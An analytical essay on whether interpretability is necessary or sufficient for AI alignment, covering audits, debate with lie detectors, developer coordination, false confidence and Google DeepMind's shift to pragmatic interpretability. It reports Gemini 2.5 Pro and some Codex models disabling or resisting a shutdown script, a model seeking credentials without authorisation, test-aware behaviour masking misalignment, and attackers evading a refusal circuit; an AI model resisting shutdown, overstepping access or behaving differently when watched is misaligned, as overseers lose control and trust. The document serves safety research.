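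Hardly anyone claims that understanding an AI system is sufficient for aligning it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* comes closest, claiming that perfect interpretability of a system's world model seems sufficient for robust alignment. But its approach relies on further steps to produce the alignment, such as running a handwritten search over the world model. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that people would still be in danger if researchers solved interpretability completely, and adds that nobody has ever claimed otherwise.

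The claim that understanding a system is necessary for aligning it is more common than the claim that it is sufficient. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that internal transparency is a basic requirement for aligned systems. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writes that dealing with alignment risks will require people to see inside models much more clearly than they can today.

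Whether they are right depends on what the understanding is for. The tutor could come out of training with the right aim by luck, but its developers would then have no good reason to believe it was aligned. Understanding is more plausibly a requirement for justified confidence in alignment than for alignment itself, and another method might provide that confidence. Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if they could guarantee a system's safety in some other way. Better training may eventually prevent failures, such as hidden backdoors, that researchers now have to look inside a model to find. Researchers haven't agreed on whether this will happen, though Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

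The most modest claim is that partial understanding helps. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in July 2025, describes the hope as identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and filling the gaps with other techniques. Most of the objections are compatible with this claim, so a critic has to argue that the help is too small to justify the resources it takes.

### What opacity prevents

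Amodei argues that several problems arise because nobody can see in any detail why a model does what it does. Developers can't reliably predict unintended harmful behaviour, so they can't rule it out. They discover jailbreaks only by trying prompts and seeing which ones work. Seeing inside the model might let them block jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Opacity also rules out some uses of AI, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

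Interpretability also affects the argument over how dangerous AI is. In 2025 Amodei observed that theoretical arguments about deceptive or power-seeking models completely convinced some people and struck others as laughable, and he could sympathise with both reactions. He thought people disagreed partly because nobody could observe a model thinking deceptive or power-seeking thoughts. Anthropic's later analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's search for credentials is closer to that kind of evidence, because it connects particular features to an unauthorised action while the model was taking it.

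Amodei's long-term goal is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model. Developers would scan the model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor might order an MRI before and after prescribing a drug. They would use the scan to decide what to correct and to check whether the training worked, but the training would make the corrections. Amodei is therefore claiming that interpretability is necessary, or nearly so, but not that it is sufficient.

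### Choosing the target

Interpreting a model does not determine what it should be aligned to, which is the clearest limit of interpretability. According to Barez and colleagues, current research generally uses mechanistic methods to help verify and control a model's behaviour, and separate methods to specify what that behaviour should be. Constitutional AI, for example, specifies it with a written set of principles. How to combine the two kinds of method remains an open question.

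Understanding a system in more detail would not be enough to align it. Suppose an AI tutor has one concept of "good for the pupil" that matches a doctor's use of the phrase and another that matches a parent's. A perfect description of the tutor would include both concepts, and could include a prediction of how the tutor would behave if it pursued either one, but the developers would still have to decide which to use.

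People would still choose a system's aims better if they could see the concepts it had learned. For example, if they saw that an AI tutor's concept of understanding also covered pupils who had memorised the answers, they could reject that concept before making it the tutor's aim. *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk on how people and machines might communicate, suggests that interpretability could also help each side learn the other's concepts. People care about some things that machines have no concepts for yet, and machines may represent other things that matter to people but that nobody has described in human language. Learning each other's concepts would give people better aims to choose from.

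A description of what an AI system has learned still leaves people to choose which values it should have. Similarly, a patient who learns her diagnosis must still decide whether she prefers a longer life or less pain, but she can hardly decide well without knowing the diagnosis. The argument therefore shows that understanding a system is not enough to align it, but gives almost no reason to doubt that understanding helps.

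### Replacing a bad aim

Developers who discover that the tutor's aim is to please its pupils don't automatically know how to change that aim. They can discard the tutor and train another, but if the training method keeps producing the same aim, they will have to repeat this indefinitely.

A rough calculation shows how much this response depends on the training method. Suppose an audit passes every tutor with the right aim and mistakenly passes 5% of the others.

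| Share of training runs that produce the right aim | Average number of runs before a tutor passes | Chance that a tutor which passes has the right aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 17 | 17% |
| None | 20 | 0% |

With a poor training method, the developers pay for many runs and end up mostly with tutors that the audit passed by mistake. A better audit would help, but if no run produces a tutor with the right aim, the developers will have no tutor they can use, even with a perfect audit.

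The first of two good replies is that interpretability can guide the training itself. Goodfire calls its version of this "intentional design", and its main principle is to avoid working against what the model learns from the training data. Blocking a concept that the model needs to fit the data eventually fails, as with the penalty on a "deception" latent, because the model represents the concept in another way. Goodfire instead wants to use a model's features to predict how each piece of training data would change the model. The tutor's developers could then look for lessons that would strengthen "eager to please" and rewrite them before training. Goodfire is describing its own method, so its account is not independent evidence that the method works.

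The other reply is that interpretability can make other alignment methods usable. For example, in debate, two copies of a system argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Suppose developers had a perfect lie detector that read the copies' internal activity, and had the two copies debate what the first copy's goal was. A copy that cared only about winning this debate would have to answer truthfully, because the detector would expose a lie, and if the copy stayed silent, its opponent could win by answering. If both copies refused to answer, the developers would learn that they cared about something beyond the debate, but not what it was. Without the detector, the developers couldn't trust anything either copy said about its goals.

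The scheme has weaknesses. A system might mislead people using only true statements, and a detector that is right 99% of the time could miss a crucial lie. Still, the scheme shows how progress on inner alignment could indirectly help with outer alignment. Some training methods have a well-chosen target but don't guarantee that the trained system will pursue it. A reliable way to identify the system's aim would remove that obstacle, which would be a substantial contribution if inner alignment is the hardest part of the problem. In 2020 Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, and all of them relied on some way of seeing inside the model.

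The tools also have to be affordable. If checking and retraining a model doubled its cost, developers who did this might fall behind those who didn't, and even an effective method would then protect only the people who used it.

### Acting on a warning

A clear warning that a system is dangerous may be nearly useless if even one developer ignores it. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in *AGI Ruin* (2022). A developer that found a dangerous aim in its system might refuse to run it, but a rival might then build a similar system and run it anyway.

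Even if most developers are responsible, the chance that all of them stop can be discouragingly low. Suppose five developers could each build the dangerous system, and each has a 90% chance of stopping when it sees the evidence. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is only 59% (0.9⁵). For that chance to reach 90%, each developer would need about a 98% chance of stopping.

Segerie adds that people understand nuclear weapons well and have still come close to using them by accident. He argues that enough coordination would keep humanity safe, whereas no amount of interpretability would be enough on its own. He accepts that a version of this argument applies to alignment research in general. A rival can ignore a safe training method as easily as a warning, so the argument is a reason to work on coordination as well, but it gives little reason to prefer other technical work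 to interpretability.

Amodei expects that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown essentially impossible. He proposes using chip export controls to secure a lead of one or two years, and spending part of that time on interpretability. He also wants the law to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

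His own dates suggest that the timing would be tight. In 2025 he bet strongly that a reliable scan would exist by some point between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. A two-year delay starting in 2026 would end in 2028, before the scan was expected. Anthropic's target of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027 would fit this schedule much better, if the company can meet it.

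Interpretability could also make coordination easier. Developers are more likely to stop together if they can all inspect the same evidence, and a government may find a model's recorded plan to deceive its overseers more convincing than a theoretical argument that models could make one. Experiments on networks can't determine how much difference this would make, because that depends on politics.

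### Safe parts and safe wholes

People may be unable to interpret a system even when they understand all its parts and how those parts connect. Engineers understand transistors and know how to wire them into a processor, write programs for it, and use those programs to train a neural network, but they still don't understand what the trained network is doing.

Safety is also hard to build up from parts. A person could watch every logic gate in a computer, confirm that each worked correctly, and still not notice that the program was stealing money. Similarly, well-intentioned people can form a harmful organisation if no one sees the whole of it. Very capable members might avoid this by working out how their actions would combine, but each would need to understand both their own job and the organisation.

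Segerie makes a similar argument against listing a model's features and checking each for danger. A model with a feature for guns may be planning to use one, or may only be able to recognise one. The dangerous properties are abilities such as hacking or manipulating people, which can arise from features that are harmless by themselves. Checking combinations quickly becomes impossible, since a dictionary with a million latents contains about 500 billion pairs. Some of what matters may also be outside the model, like the tutor's notes on its pupils.

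People do build large systems that they understand. A well-designed program consists of parts that interact in a few agreed ways, so a programmer can change one part without studying the rest. Those who see alignment as mostly an engineering problem will expect to build AI systems from understandable parts the same way. But training doesn't normally produce networks with such clean divisions, and if the parts are themselves AI systems, ordinary language may be too imprecise to connect them.

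This is a strong argument against certifying the tutor as safe just because each of its features looks safe, but a much weaker one against tests of the whole system. Developers can steer one feature to see how it affects the tutor's replies with everything else in place, without assuming that safe features add up to a safe tutor.

### Faster capabilities and false confidence

Interpretability could do harm by making AI more capable before anyone can make it safe. Segerie gives the example of induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier, and reports that understanding them has led to better network designs. His other example is a method for making language models run faster, which closely resembles a tool that interpretability researchers use to read a model's intermediate predictions. But the paper that introduced the method doesn't cite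 the tool, so the resemblance is weak evidence that interpretability research led to the method.

Segerie's more general reason is that capabilities are easier to improve than safety because developers can measure them more clearly. If he is right, developers may use any insight into how networks work to make models faster long before they use it for oversight. There is no good estimate of how large this effect has been. It would depend on the project, since a general theory of how networks learn offers more to someone who wants a faster model than a deception detector does.

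Understanding a model can also help attackers. Barez and colleagues point out that someone who has access to a model and knows which circuit makes it refuse dangerous requests could write requests that don't activate that circuit. Methods for correcting a model's factual errors can insert errors just as easily. Barez and colleagues think researchers should therefore be careful about what they publish and when, but should not keep the whole field secret, because open research also lets outsiders find faults in the tools.

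False confidence may be the more serious danger. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception. Suppose the team had thought there was a 20% chance of such a circuit, equally likely to be anywhere, and that it would certainly recognise the circuit if it looked in the right place. The chance that the model contains one should then fall only to

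(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

A manager who hears "no deception circuit" will probably imagine a much lower figure. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how much of a model they examined and with which tools, and claim only that they found nothing in that part.

Careful work can also be wrong. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) studied small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as the rotations of a shape, and proposed that the networks had learned a particular algorithm. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them. These were tiny networks with a well-understood task, so researchers should expect at least as much revision when they explain a language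 model.

A more pessimistic version of the argument is that a deceptive system could encrypt its thoughts so that an auditor could not read them. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that deception in a network's weights is probably impossible, in general, to distinguish from harmless randomness. But it argues that training finds particular kinds of algorithm, which are far from the most cryptic possible. This is a fair reply to the claim that detecting deception is impossible, but it is less reassuring if developers train a model against their own monitors.

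### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

Even useful research can be a poor use of time if other work would be more useful. In 2023 Segerie thought that too many newcomers to AI safety were choosing interpretability. At one advanced training programme that June, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability, and one organisation's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. He suspected that the subject attracted people because it was interesting and suited their mathematical training.

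He would have moved many of them to adversarial testing, tests for dangerous capabilities, technical work for regulators, or explaining the risks to the public. He also preferred to keep AI systems reasoning in plain English, so that people could monitor that reasoning instead of the systems' internal activity. His motto was that prevention is better than cure. Written reasoning has proved useful but incomplete, as the steering experiments with Claude's "desperate" vector showed.

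In a reply to Segerie's post, Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with this way of judging research. He argued that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand, so a critic's failure to see how interpretability will help is weak evidence that it won't. In another exchange about the post, a reader complained that Segerie had listed alternatives without arguing that they were more valuable. Both complaints are fair, though Ngo's would apply to almost any line of basic research. Segerie has since become more optimistic about progress in interpretability, mainly because of SAEs and steering, but he stands by his view of the field's priorities.

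Interpretability research can still be expensive. Barez and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the largest models are far bigger. They recommend estimating how much safety additional spending on interpretability would add, compared with spending the same money elsewhere. That depends on what others are working on. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* considers the view that improving models by trial and error takes fewer resources for now than pausing to develop deeper theories. It notes that people who hold this view should still hope that others are developing those theories.

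### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. For example, a team that wants to stop future models from behaving differently when tested could try to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

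The team gave two main reasons. First, researchers can now directly study behaviours in recent models that they could previously only speculate about, including scheming and recognising tests. Second, the ambitious approach had made disappointing progress. Models now work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their computation harder to trace. Experiments can also mislead, because when researchers disable one component to see what it does, others may take over its job. The team doesn't rule out that reverse-engineering will succeed one day, but says interpretability can be useful without it.

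Its leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The team learned that the original result was unreliable without having to understand most of the model. However, the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that removing it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers must check for it.

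In another case, the team studied a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a setting that would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not cover other models.

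In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda presents the change as a way to have more impact on safety. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on this approach. The team answers "Maybe?" to the charge that it has given up, because it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering but kept the goal that reverse-engineering was meant to serve.

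### The case for understanding more

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that an OpenAI researcher wrote in a personal capacity the same month, defends the older goal. It compares the pragmatic approach to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that developers who know why a method works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

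The essay reports that the ambitious approach is progressing. A well-known explanation from 2022 of how a language model picks the right name to finish a sentence used more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head had 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 in all. The researcher's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison makes the newer work look better than it is, because the team trained new models to be easy to interpret instead of explaining existing ones. The essay also says that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones.

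A commenter doubts that the goal is coherent, since no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Even answering one question about the model with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in it that made the answer wrong. If ambitious researchers settle for answers that are merely more robust, the commenter sees little difference between them and pragmatic researchers. Another reader replies that a warning signal becomes unreliable once developers optimise against it, whereas developers who understand the cause of a problem could fix the cause instead.

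*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how pragmatic researchers judge methods. A method can improve a safety measure or teach people a good deal about how the model works without doing the other. If researchers drop every project that loses to a simpler method, the essay argues, they will end up choosing projects by the measure alone. The essay suggests that natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, because nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation and the description may be invented.

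That judgement is too harsh on the autoencoders, which led researchers to faulty training examples that they could confirm independently. The worry about incentives is reasonable, but DeepMind's proposal partly addresses it, since a proxy task can test understanding directly. The tutor's developers could predict, before running it, which one-sentence change to its instructions would make it stop praising the proud pupil's wrong proof. They could do this without a complete account of the tutor, and anyone who wanted such an account would have to make similar predictions to show that it was correct.
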